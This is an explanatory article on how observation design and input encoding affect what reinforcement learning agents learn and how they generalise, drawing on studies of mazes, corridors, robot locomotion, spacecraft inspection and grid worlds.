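For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the latent variables start at zero instead of −0.372 and that each stage converges. The first goal is a red cross, whose overlap with itself is 4.52 + 8.88 − 2 × 0.41, or about 12.6. Training raises its value from 0 to 1.43. Red's share of that value is 1.43 × (4.52 − 0.41) / 12.6, or about 0.47, and the cross shape accounts for the remaining 0.97 (figures are rounded). The other rows below are calculated the same way.

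| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

When the second stage begins, the red diamond already has a value of 0.42 because it is red. Training has to add only 1.02 instead of 1.43, so the diamond shape ends at 0.40, compared with 0.63 for an agent trained on the red diamond alone (blocking). The cross shape keeps most of its value, falling from 0.97 to 0.82 (persistence). The red cross now has a total value of 1.86 and the red diamond 1.43, so when this simulated agent reaches one of the two, it chooses the red cross about 60% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only the red diamond.

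Reversing the order leaves the cross shape at 0.36 instead of 0.82. Brown and Young note that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which several cues share one prediction error. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone later added to the light.

### How accurate are the predictions?

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler or altered versions. The loss in the table measures the mismatch between the predicted and observed probabilities of reaching one object, the other or neither, so lower is better. The first loss column is for agents left out of the fit, and the second is for two-stage agents when the fit used only single-stage agents. The last column shows how often the model correctly predicted the preferred object after being fitted to all the agents, again excluding near-ties.

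| Version | Loss, agents left out | Loss, two-stage from single-stage | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Feature pairs, but no confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 | 85.6% |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

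Ignoring the first stage worsens the predictions most, which supports the finding that early preferences persist. Removing feature confusion also worsens them. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference, so although order has a real effect in the red cross example, it accounts for only a small part of the variation between agents.

Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices reach a loss of 0.092, the lowest possible for any model of this form. When fitted to all agents, the full model closes about 79% of the gap between the loss from equal probabilities and this minimum. It uses 57 numbers, compared with 7,152 for the direct scores.

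The 87.7% figure somewhat overstates accuracy because it excludes tests in which the agent reached the two objects at similar rates, including many in which it rarely reached either. When Brown and Young considered only the runs that ended at an object, more of these tests counted and accuracy fell to 79.0%. This figure is more comparable to the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also concerned the choice between two objects. An agent's other choices therefore predict its preferences better than its training goals do, but the training goals still predict a great deal.

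### Why did shape win here and colour elsewhere?

Agents in Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line mazes seemed to follow colour, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced mainly to the RGB channel that each agent happened to use. Brown and Young's agents followed shape more than colour on average, but individual shapes and colours varied widely in their influence. The diagonal of SSᵀ, which measures each feature's strength, is 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. An experimenter who had used only red and blue diamonds would have concluded that agents follow colour more than shape.

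Brown and Young attribute the shape result to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, citing two studies of image classifiers, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018). The second study gives this explanation little support. Before training, Feinman and Lake's convolutional network matched objects by shape 38% of the time, by colour 42% and by texture 20%. It developed a strong preference for shape after training on categories defined by shape. Training on colour categories produced a preference for colour with less data.

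Feinman and Lake put texture in a fourth image channel because an untrained network already favoured shape when they drew the texture into the RGB channels. The same kind of network could therefore start with or without a shape bias, depending on how the designer represented the texture.

Other evidence counts against a general convolutional bias towards shape. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared networks that did equally well on ordinary images and found that they differed widely on negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose* (2021), colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the answer equally well in a set of simple drawings. All three types of network tested, including a convolutional one, overwhelmingly used colour.

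The closest comparison in reinforcement learning is *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017). Its agent had a convolutional network, learned by policy gradients and saw a 3D room as RGB pixels. After learning, for example, that the made-up word "dax" meant a black pencil, the agent had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had also learned eight shape words and eight colour words tended to choose by colour. Agents showed a notable preference for shape only after training on twenty shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier because the agent receives it directly in the RGB values but has to work out shape.

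The three maze studies differ in many ways at once:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
| Width of a cell | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Background | textured | textured, black or grey | not black |
| Training goals | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | black, red or blue; four shapes |
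| Network | IMPALA, a deeper convolutional network | IMPALA | three convolutional layers |

Larger cells make shapes easier to see, whereas shrinking the original mazes often erased the line. Brown and Young's cells also line up with the steps their network's filters take across the image, so a cross produces the same pattern of responses in every cell, apart from the influence of its surroundings.

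The floor colour may matter as well. On a black floor, a red cross and a blue cross share no active channel, so a network that has learned to find one may miss the other. Brown and Young's floor can't be black, because agents could find black goals on it. If it is white, red and blue crosses both appear dark in the green channel, so what a network learns about a cross of one colour carries over easily to the other. Neither study tested this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried a grey floor, which made lines of every colour visible in all three channels. When the alternative was the yellow gem, agents then chose red and green lines equally often, although many agents navigated worse.

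The way the shapes are drawn could explain why some are stronger than others. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that classifiers first learn the features that account for the most variation in the raw pixels. In its set of red and green digits, colour accounted for about 25% of that variation. If the same is true of these agents, a shape's strength should depend partly on how many pixels it changes and how much it differs from the other shapes. Brown and Young don't report testing this, so it is still unknown why the cross is more than twice as strong as the diamond.

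## What does an agent learn when observations leave something out or add something irrelevant?

Brown and Young's agents saw the whole maze, but many agents see less than they need, or much more. Missing information can make correct behaviour impossible. An agent with surplus information can still behave correctly, but it may learn other ways to earn the same reward in training, and these can fail later.

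### Two corridors that look the same

Aliasing occurs when different states produce the same observation, as with MiniGrid's slope reading. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor. The goal is at the left end in half the episodes and at the right end in the other half, and the opposite end is always a dead end. The middle cell looks the same in both cases, but reaching the goal requires opposite moves.

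| Agent in the middle cell | Moves needed, goal on the left | Moves needed, goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 | never arrives |
| Picks left or right at random | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| Remembers where it has just been | 1 | 3 |

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. If it always goes left from the middle and the goal is on the right, it walks into the dead end, steps back and goes left again, forever. Choosing left or right with equal probability breaks the loop. Each mistake adds two moves, so the agent reaches the goal in three moves on average. An agent with memory can try left first and go right if it has just come back from a dead end.

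Aliasing is a harder problem than the false similarity created by integer codes. A network can learn to separate a 6 from an 8, but no set of weights gives two outputs for one input. (Reward shaping runs into the same limit, as a later section explains.)

### When avoiding a danger means avoiding the goal

Now suppose a trap replaces the dead end, giving a reward of −2 and ending the episode, and the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0. The goal still gives 1. Going left and going right both average (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5, so the best policy is to stay put. The agent never visits the goal because it can't tell which side the goal is on.

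In general, suppose a place is dangerous in a share p of cases, with cost C, and otherwise earns R. Approaching it pays only if:

(1 − p)R > pC

With R = 1 and C = 10, the agent should stay away once more than one case in eleven is dangerous. More training won't change this, because avoidance is the best response to the observation. A clue would change it, such as a light at the entrance showing where the trap is, as long as the agent can still see or remember the light when it chooses.

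Averages are also hard to learn when the hidden cause changes slowly. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives an example with two actions. Action a always earns 1. Action b earns 5 for the first 800 tries, −10 for the next 800, and keeps alternating this way, so it averages −2.5. In a simulation that alternated the two actions, Q-learning with a fixed step size kept adjusting its estimate for b to recent outcomes, so the estimate never settled.

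### A learner that only avoids harm

Ameloot therefore drops averages and rewards. In his model, the agent perceives each state only as a set of features, which are true-or-false facts such as "dark floor". An action may lead to any of several next states, and the model assigns them no probabilities. Some actions in some states can produce an aversive signal, which represents harm.

A policy lists the allowed actions for each feature. The agent may take an action if at least one feature of the current state allows it, and a state is blocked if its features allow no action. The policy is a strategy for a start state if that state is not blocked and, in every state, no allowed action can cause harm or lead to a blocked state.

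Ameloot's algorithm, A-learning, begins by allowing every action for every feature. When an action causes harm or leads to a blocked state, the algorithm permanently removes that action from every feature present when the agent took it, then restarts the task.

Suppose a pit and a safe patch of ground both appear to the agent only as "dark floor". After one fall, the agent never again steps forward on dark floor, so it avoids the safe patch too. It does this whatever the ratio of pits to safe patches, whereas an agent that learns averages would step forward or not depending on that ratio. If the safe patch also has the feature "grass", and grass never appears where stepping forward causes trouble, grass still allows the step. But if the sun was shining during the fall, "sunshine" no longer allows the step either, although it had nothing to do with the pit.

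Ameloot proves that if a strategy exists for a start state, A-learning never removes any part of it. The first such removal would require harm or a blocked state, and the definition of a strategy rules out both. Ameloot also proves that once the list of allowed actions stops changing, every attempt from a start state that still has an allowed action avoids harm and blocked states. The list must eventually stop changing because it is finite and only shrinks, but the agent can't generally tell when this has happened.

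An agent can also learn to avoid harm without learning to do its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops. In one task, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. The agent did land when trained with the paper's method, which keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that already has some useful knowledge of the task.

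Ameloot gets his agents to do something useful by treating lateness as harm. In his grid task, the agent must reach a target before a timer runs out, and its single feature combines the offset to the target with the time left. He proves that a strategy always exists, namely walking straight to the target whenever the distance is less than the time remaining.

The time left is essential here. If the agent saw only the offset (a variation that Ameloot doesn't consider), it could wait at the start until the timer ran out, when every action counts as harm. The offset would be the same as at the beginning, so a strategy could not allow any action at that offset, even with plenty of time left.

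### Leaving out the remaining time

The same omission was common in reinforcement learning benchmarks, which often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that doesn't know how much time is left faces a form of aliasing, because states that differ only in the remaining time look identical to it.

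The paper's simplest example has two places. The agent can stay in the first for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1, but it can't return, and each further step in the second gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to jump on the last step. If the episode is longer than one step, an agent that can't tell which step is the last does best by never jumping.

In another example, the agent moves through a grid with a goal that gives a reward of 50 in one corner and a goal that gives 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying still gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that observes how many steps remain stays still when both goals are out of reach, while an agent without that information heads for the nearest goal anyway.

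Here the best action from each starting cell doesn't depend on the clock, so the error comes from how the agent learns. Q-learning adds the next cell's value to its target when an episode continues, but not when time runs out. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so it averages their targets. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 12 or more, although no episode is long enough to reach the goal from there. They stored the values in a table, so the error occurs even without function approximation.

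Pardo and colleagues also gave PPO the remaining time as an extra input on 19 simulated robot tasks, and it did better than the standard agent on several of them. On some tasks, the standard agent kept pace at first and then stopped improving. As it got better at staying upright, more of its episodes ended at the time limit, so its value estimates received more conflicting targets. A one-legged hopping robot given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which the researchers call a "photo finish".

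That jump makes sense only if the episode ends there. If the designer uses the limit only to restart the agent in varied situations, the task itself has no deadline. It is then better to change the learning rule so that it still adds the estimated value of the last state at the time limit, as if the episode had continued. With this change, the hopper trained on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

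More recent software builds in this distinction. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for reinforcement learning, uses a value of zero after a true ending and a supplied continuation value after a cut-off. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead lets episodes run past the nominal limit until the discounted rewards left out are too small to matter. By its formula, with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, keeping the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps.

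### When an agent's own habits hide the real cause

Ameloot proves that adding features to an agent's observations never destroys an existing policy, because the agent can ignore them. Any good policy therefore remains available, but the agent may learn a different one.

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe one way this happens, which they call policy confounding. A trained agent visits only some of the possible states. Along its usual path, a convenient feature may predict the reward as well as the real cause does, and the network can then stop using the cause. The agent's own behaviour creates this correlation, whereas in the cheese-and-dish mazes the designers created it by putting the two objects together.

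*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this with a task called Key2Door. The agent walks along a corridor of six cells, with a key in cell 1 and a door beyond cell 6. It sees its location and whether it has the key. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. In training, the agent always starts in cell 2, so a competent agent steps left, takes the key and walks right to the door. It always has the key by the time it reaches cell 6, so going right from there always works. If a test starts the agent in cell 6 without the key, an agent that has learned to always go right from that cell walks straight to the door and gets no reward for reaching it.

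The formal definition compares the reward expected when the agent reaches cell 6 by following its policy to the reward expected when an experimenter puts it there, with or without the key. If the two differ, the policy has confounded a representation that contains only the location.

Suau and colleagues found such habits in three small grid worlds. In one, a coloured signal at the start shows which of two goals is correct. The agent learns a separate path for each colour, so it can then infer the colour from its location instead of remembering the signal. When the researchers added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, it went to the wrong goal. In another task, Diversion, the agent sees the full state. It learns a route along the top row and stops using the input for its row, then fails when a road sign forces it onto the bottom row.

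PPO agents first improved in both the training and test versions of these tasks, then got worse in the test version as they settled on one path. Agents trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, kept doing well in both. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which still contains detours from its early exploration. When Suau and colleagues cut the store from 100,000 steps to 10,000 in the coloured-signal task, DQN's test performance fell too. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in that task, but adding random actions didn't always prevent it in their version of Key2Door.

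A table avoids this particular problem, since "cell 6 with the key" and "cell 6 without the key" have separate entries.

### Which learning rules weaken the habit?

Suau argues that using the advantage, as many policy-gradient methods do, counteracts these habits. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies each update by the return that followed the action. The advantage is that return minus the value the agent expected. Researchers usually subtract the expected value to reduce noise.

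Suppose the agent's value estimate uses only its location. The table gives Suau's figures for moving right in cell 6, where the return is 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Visits to cell 6 with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
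| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With plain returns, every visit with the key strengthens "go right" by the same amount, and going right without the key produces no update at all, because the return is 0. With advantages, the common case soon stops mattering, while the rare mistake produces a strong correction. Suau's theorem gives the general rule:

advantage = (1 − P) × (Q − Q′)

Here P is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs that share its representation, Q is its return, and Q′ is the average return of the other pairs. The factor 1 − P is smaller for more common pairs.

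Averaged over unlimited data, both versions give the same policy gradient. The difference arises because real updates use small batches, which may contain no visits to cell 6 without the key.

Suau trained agents on the three grid worlds with PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, using ten random seeds for each. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, but those trained on plain returns did poorly in the test versions. In parts of the corridor, changing the key input barely affected the choices of the agents trained on returns. Larger batches helped these agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the coloured-signal task.

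PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau suggests that normalisation is the cause. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the shrinking of common cases. When he turned normalisation on in Key2Door, the agents failed the test again.

The experiments support the claim about the learning rule, but why the rule helps is less certain. In the coloured-signal task, agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of paths, while the other agents settled on one path per colour. Varied paths alone weaken the false correlation, so the benefit may come partly from what the agents experienced and partly from how the updates weighted it. Suau and his earlier co-authors built all three environments to expose the problem, and he draws no conclusion about larger tasks.

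### Scoreboards, clouds and other scenery

Images contain many more features that an agent can rely on by mistake. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving forward. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures. These change as the player advances, so in a familiar level an agent can use them to tell what to do next.

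An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are small compared with the training score, so the scoreboard explains only a small part of the failure on new levels. A timer, which an agent may need in a task with a deadline, can therefore hurt performance on new levels in a game where it helps the agent memorise the training levels.

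Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. They divide an observation into a part that represents the state the same way in every level and a part whose form varies between levels. In a linear control problem with a single training level, the agent can perform equally well using either part or any mixture of them, which resembles the choice between cheese and dish. They prove that gradient descent doesn't remove the level-specific part in a one-step version of the problem. In experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

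Covering the scoreboard is better evidence than the saliency maps, because a map can suggest where to look, but only changing the input shows how much the agent depends on what is there. Saliency maps can expose a known shortcut. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) trained agents on game images with hints planted along the top edge, and the maps showed which agents used the hints. But *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) altered the displayed score in an Atari game in several ways and found that performance fell by different amounts even though the maps looked similar.

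Later work has tried to use saliency maps in training. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many value functions fit the training data equally well while relying on different pixels, and few of them work in new states. Its method also trains the network to predict its own saliency map. The resulting agents relied mainly on the important parts of the image, while the comparison agents still depended somewhat on the background.

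### Can return alone teach an agent what to ignore?

Many methods for ignoring irrelevant inputs add a separate training objective, such as predicting what will happen next. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) tested whether the ordinary reinforcement learning objective is enough. They multiplied each input variable by its own learned weight between 0 and 1. These weights form a mask that is the same in every state and starts at 0.5 for every variable.

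One study added 40 irrelevant variables to each observation in 12 simulated robot tasks. Half were random noise, and half were fixed functions of the agent's latest action. None affected the reward or the robot. The study trained agents with three common algorithms (SAC, TD3 and PPO) and compared them with agents that received only the relevant variables.

Averaged over the tasks, ordinary networks did consistently worse with the irrelevant variables. The mask removed much of this difference. An agent can therefore learn from return to ignore irrelevant inputs, but in these experiments the network's design strongly affected how well it did so.

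The masks rarely divided variables cleanly into relevant and irrelevant. In an easier task, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, all but two of the weights settled near 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the weights stayed between those values, though relevant variables still tended to have higher weights than irrelevant ones. Training the mask with the signal from either the policy or the value function worked, but training one shared mask with both brought returns close to zero.

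Senapati and Hanna use a small linear problem to show why irrelevant inputs slow learning even with unlimited data. The correct output is mx + c, where x averages zero, and the model also receives an irrelevant number d, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because d averages 0.5, the model can temporarily use it to produce part of the constant c. If the weights start at zero, the first update gives d half as much weight as the constant term, and later updates have to remove that weight. Their equations imply that the slowest part of the error shrinks about fifteen times more slowly than it would without d. Subtracting 0.5 from d would remove this delay, so a designer can sometimes prevent the problem by centring the inputs.

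For SAC and TD3, the test episodes also used new versions of the irrelevant variables. An ordinary network's lower score could therefore come from slow learning, reliance on the training versions, or both. The linear problem explains only the slow learning.

The irrelevant variables in this study never helped to predict reward, which makes them easier to discard than Sonic's scoreboard. Training a mask on return in those 47 levels would probably keep the scoreboard, because the agent earns points by using it. Key2Door poses a different problem for a mask. The agent needs both its location and the key input, so it would not behave correctly if the mask switched off either one for the whole corridor.

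## Does the encoding change what is learned, or only how fast?

There is a short argument that the encoding doesn't matter in the end. Suppose a rule f converts one encoding into another, x′ = f(x), without losing anything, so that f⁻¹ turns x′ back into x. Take any policy π that works from x, and define a policy for x′ that first converts back:

π′(a | x′) = π(a | f⁻¹(x′))

This policy chooses each action with the same probability as the original policy in every situation, so it earns the same return. Every policy available under one encoding is therefore available under the other, so the best achievable return is the same under both.

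An agent that stores its values in a table learns at the same speed with either encoding, because it uses the encoding only as a label. A neural network has to learn to convert one encoding into the other. If x′ = Ax, its first layer can use the weights WA⁻¹ in place of W and compute exactly what it computed before. Other conversions may need more units or layers, but a large enough network can approximate them. On this view, the encoding affects how fast the network learns, and enough data and a large enough network remove the difference.

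A sceptic can add that many failures blamed on the encoding come from missing information. No rule can recover the goal's position from MiniGrid's slope reading, so an agent that walks the wrong way because of that reading doesn't show that the encoding itself changes what is learned.

### Where the argument stops

The argument is valid, but it concerns which policies exist. It doesn't establish which one training will find.

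Changing the encoding can sharply increase the data needed for learning. By the AᵀA result, dividing a feature by 100 divides its part of each update in a linear model by 10,000. The model may eventually reach the same answer with either scaling, but real training is finite and may end before then.

An agent's early behaviour also determines which data it collects. In the corridor with the trap, the agent whose only feature was its position headed left after a single collision. If it always moves towards the higher estimate, it receives only rewards of 0 and −1 unless an episode starts at the goal. Its single weight can't become positive on such data, however long it trains. An agent with one-hot cells could still reach the goal. Occasional random moves would solve the first agent's problem by giving it different experience.

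Several policies can also earn the same training reward, as heading for the cheese and heading for the dish did. Both encodings allow all of these policies, but the equivalence gives no reason to expect training to produce the same one under both. Which one the agent learns matters once it meets new situations.

### What studies of simulated walkers measured

Two studies from 2020 tested observation choices on simulated robots. In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) used four standard tasks: balancing a double pendulum, and making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah" run. They kept the reward and actions fixed, trained with the SAC algorithm and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

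Kim and Ha came close to testing the equivalence argument when they compared two ways of describing the same robot pose. Generalised coordinates give the position of the robot's trunk and the angles of its joints, while maximal coordinates give the position and rotation of every body part. Kim and Ha saw no notable difference between the learning curves.

Changing what information the agents received had larger effects. Agents that received only raw sensor readings learned worst on average in the three running tasks, and adding the robot's height and linear velocity helped a lot. Adding the hopper's horizontal position slowed learning significantly, although an agent could ignore it. Adding a clock, a frame counter or random numbers had no noticeable effect. Kim and Ha suspect that an input does harm when it dominates early learning but is irrelevant over longer horizons.

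They then automated the choice. Their search starts with the raw sensors, adds a group of related inputs and trains an agent, usually for 200,000 steps. It keeps the group if the average training reward improves. To remove useless inputs, it trains another agent with dropout, which randomly blanks some inputs so the policy doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. It then replaces one input at a time with random values from that input's usual range. If the score doesn't fall, the search can delete the input.

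The hopper's horizontal position shows how much this test depends on the agent's training:

| Share of inputs blanked in training | Normal score | Score with horizontal position randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 688 | 1,010 |
| 10% | 1,051 | 1,451 |
| 5% | 1,138 | 1,316 |
| 1% | 2,685 | 983 |

In the first three rows, the agent does better without a true reading, so the input looks harmful. In the last row, the agent has learned to depend on the input, so the same test would mark it as essential. The test therefore measures what one trained policy uses, which may differ from what the task requires. Kim and Ha chose 10%.

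Across the 30 searches on running tasks, the algorithm selected the robot's linear velocity 26 times and ground-contact flags only five times. Agents learned at least as fast with the selected inputs as with the default observations on every task except the half-cheetah.

*A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) still lists this as the only algorithm for automating the choice of observations. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) describes choosing observations by trial and error instead, comparing the training return reached with several candidate sets. Both methods treat two encodings as equal if the agent earns the same reward with each, even if it behaves differently.

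The second study, *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020), used a different simulator and the TD3 algorithm, again with ten runs per experiment. Some of the inputs it added only restated what the agent could already work out. Adding the positions of the joints, which follow from their angles, made a 3D humanoid learn faster but left its final performance unchanged. Adding a signal for the current phase of the stride did the same for the hopper and didn't help the half-cheetah. These results fit the sceptical view well.

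Two other results fit less well with the idea that the encoding changes only the speed of learning. Removing the contact flags lowered the final reward of a four-legged "ant", which has six points of contact with the ground, but not of the three simpler robots. Reda and colleagues also used the output of a trained policy's last hidden layer as the observation for a new agent. The new agent learned as fast as usual at first, then levelled off at a lower score. They suggest that the trained layer represents the situations a good policy visits and can't properly represent those a beginner explores. Either change may also have lost some information.

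Both studies reported rewards and learning curves for these changes but didn't measure gaits, and two hoppers with equal scores could move quite differently. Reda and colleagues mention earlier animation research in which characters' feet slid along the ground when the network had no phase input, but that network learned from recorded motion rather than reward.

### Equal scores, different flights

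In a more recent study, *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) did measure how their agents behaved. They trained 110 PPO agents to fly a small spacecraft around another one and inspect 99 points on its surface. The agents earned reward for each new point and lost some for using fuel. All received their position and velocity. Some also received the Sun's angle, a count of the points inspected so far, or the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points.

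Agents with no extra inputs averaged a reward of 8.00, and agents given only the direction of uninspected points averaged 8.21. These scores are close even though the two groups behaved differently. The first group inspected every point in 83% of episodes, compared with 58% for the second, but its episodes lasted 1.75 times as long and used 44% more fuel.

Hamilton and colleagues also show two agents trained without extra inputs that took very different routes from the same starting point, while two agents given the Sun's angle and the direction of uninspected points both moved outwards and circled clockwise. This is suggestive, but it rests on a few example flights. The extra inputs also add new information, so the comparison can't show that re-encoding the same information would change how the agents fly.

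Any policy that works without the count also works with it, yet adding the count to position and velocity cut the rate of complete inspections from 83% to 4% and quadrupled fuel use. Agents with the count learned quickly at first, but in some configurations they stopped improving by 2 million of the 5 million training steps. An input that speeds up early learning can therefore leave the agent with a much worse policy at the end of a normal training run.

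### Absolute or agent-centred coordinates

The designer of a navigation task has to choose an origin for the coordinates. Absolute coordinates give positions relative to a fixed point, such as a corner of the room. Agent-centred coordinates give positions relative to the agent, so the coordinates of fixed objects change as it moves. If the agent sees the whole room under both encodings, one can usually be converted into the other.

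For the spacecraft, this choice hardly mattered. Agent-centred inputs gave a slight early advantage, which disappeared by 2 million steps, and final scores ranged only from 9.28 to 9.38. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the network learned the conversion because it was simple. They expect a larger effect if the craft can also rotate, but haven't fully tested this.

One of their comparisons also shows how noisy such results are. Changing only the position and velocity to the agent's frame reverses their signs. A network whose starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative should learn equally well from both versions. Yet fuel use rose from 3.23 to 3.71 metres per second, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The difference most likely came from the random seeds, so the reported intervals are too narrow to settle small differences between encodings. The effect of the count is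 far larger than this difference.

The choice of frame can matter a great deal in grids. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, Charniak (2020) trained agents with REINFORCE in a 7 × 7 grid with walls around the edge, then tested them with the goal in places where it had never been during training. The agent-centred version padded the grid to 11 × 11 so the whole room stayed visible. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal within 100 moves, averaged over 20 repetitions.

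| Training layouts | Absolute | Agent-centred | Agent-centred, with symmetry built into the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 18% | 35% | 89% |

By a rough calculation (not Charniak's), an agent moving at random would reach the goal in about 80% of episodes, because the open area has only 25 cells. The agents with absolute coordinates did much worse, so they had learned something that misled them in the new layouts. The agent-centred agents reached the goal only modestly more often than random movement would, but their routes were direct. With 16 training layouts, they took about 2 moves more than necessary when they succeeded, compared with about 15 for the others.

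The overlap between inputs explains the difference. In absolute coordinates, "agent in row 2 beside the left wall" and "agent in row 4 beside the left wall" activate different agent inputs, so learning not to walk into the wall in one row transfers poorly to the other. In agent-centred coordinates, both positions activate the same wall input, just left of centre, so the learning transfers. A wall on the right activates a different input, so the agent has to learn to avoid it separately. Charniak's symmetric network shares weights across rotations and reflections, so learning transfers between those cases too.

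Charniak doesn't report how well these agents did in training, so some of the difference could come from slower learning. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) measured performance both in training and on new levels. They trained agents on images from arcade games until performance stopped improving, which took 200 to 400 million frames. Some views centred the image on the player, some rotated it so that the player always faced up, and some cropped it to the player's surroundings. In a simplified *Zelda*, the player had to fetch a key and reach a door, which were always on the left in training and always on the right in the test. In *Solarfox*, the player collects gems while avoiding bullets and the edges of the screen.

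| View | Zelda, training wins | Zelda, test wins | Solarfox, training wins | Solarfox, test wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 0% | 88% | 49% |
| Centred | 100% | 4% | 87% | 86% |
| Rotated | 100% | 71% | 30% | 2% |
| Centred and rotated | 100% | 49% | 74% | 55% |
| Centred, rotated and cropped | 100% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The *Solarfox* result for the centred view is the clearest evidence that encoding affects more than learning speed. Once training was complete, agents with the fixed and centred views won equally often on the levels they had trained on, but their success rates on new levels differed by 37 percentage points. Each rate is an average over only three agents, but the gap is much larger than the variation between agents.

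The *Zelda* result is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues changed more than the image. They rotated the actions together with the image, so "left" came to mean the player's left rather than the left of the screen. They also started the player facing a random direction, and replaced its picture with a plain square because agents had used the rotated picture to work out which way was left on the original map. These changes removed the information and the actions that made "go left" an easy rule to learn. Centring alone, which leaves that rule available, barely helped.

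Agent-centred views can also help agents generalise to new tasks while making training harder. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, taught agents to pick up ten kinds of object in a grid and to carry three of them to a bed, then tested them on carrying the other seven. Agents with a fixed view scored 99% in training and 40% in the test. Agents with a small window centred on themselves took longer to train and reached only 93%, but scored 60% in the test. Because the small window hid part of the room, Hill and colleagues also tried a centred window large enough to show everything. Those agents scored 64% in the test, which suggests that the gain came from centring the view on the agent and not from hiding part of the room.

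One advantage of absolute coordinates is that they describe a fixed place, or the relation between two other objects, the same way wherever the agent stands. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded an agent for eating food that a rival couldn't see and penalised it for eating food in the rival's view. Absolute coordinates made this easier when the agent didn't have to navigate, but agent-centred ones were more efficient when it did. *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level performance* (2022) found that, in a virtual foraging task, agents given both kinds of input relied heavily on the agent-centred ones and learned much worse without them.

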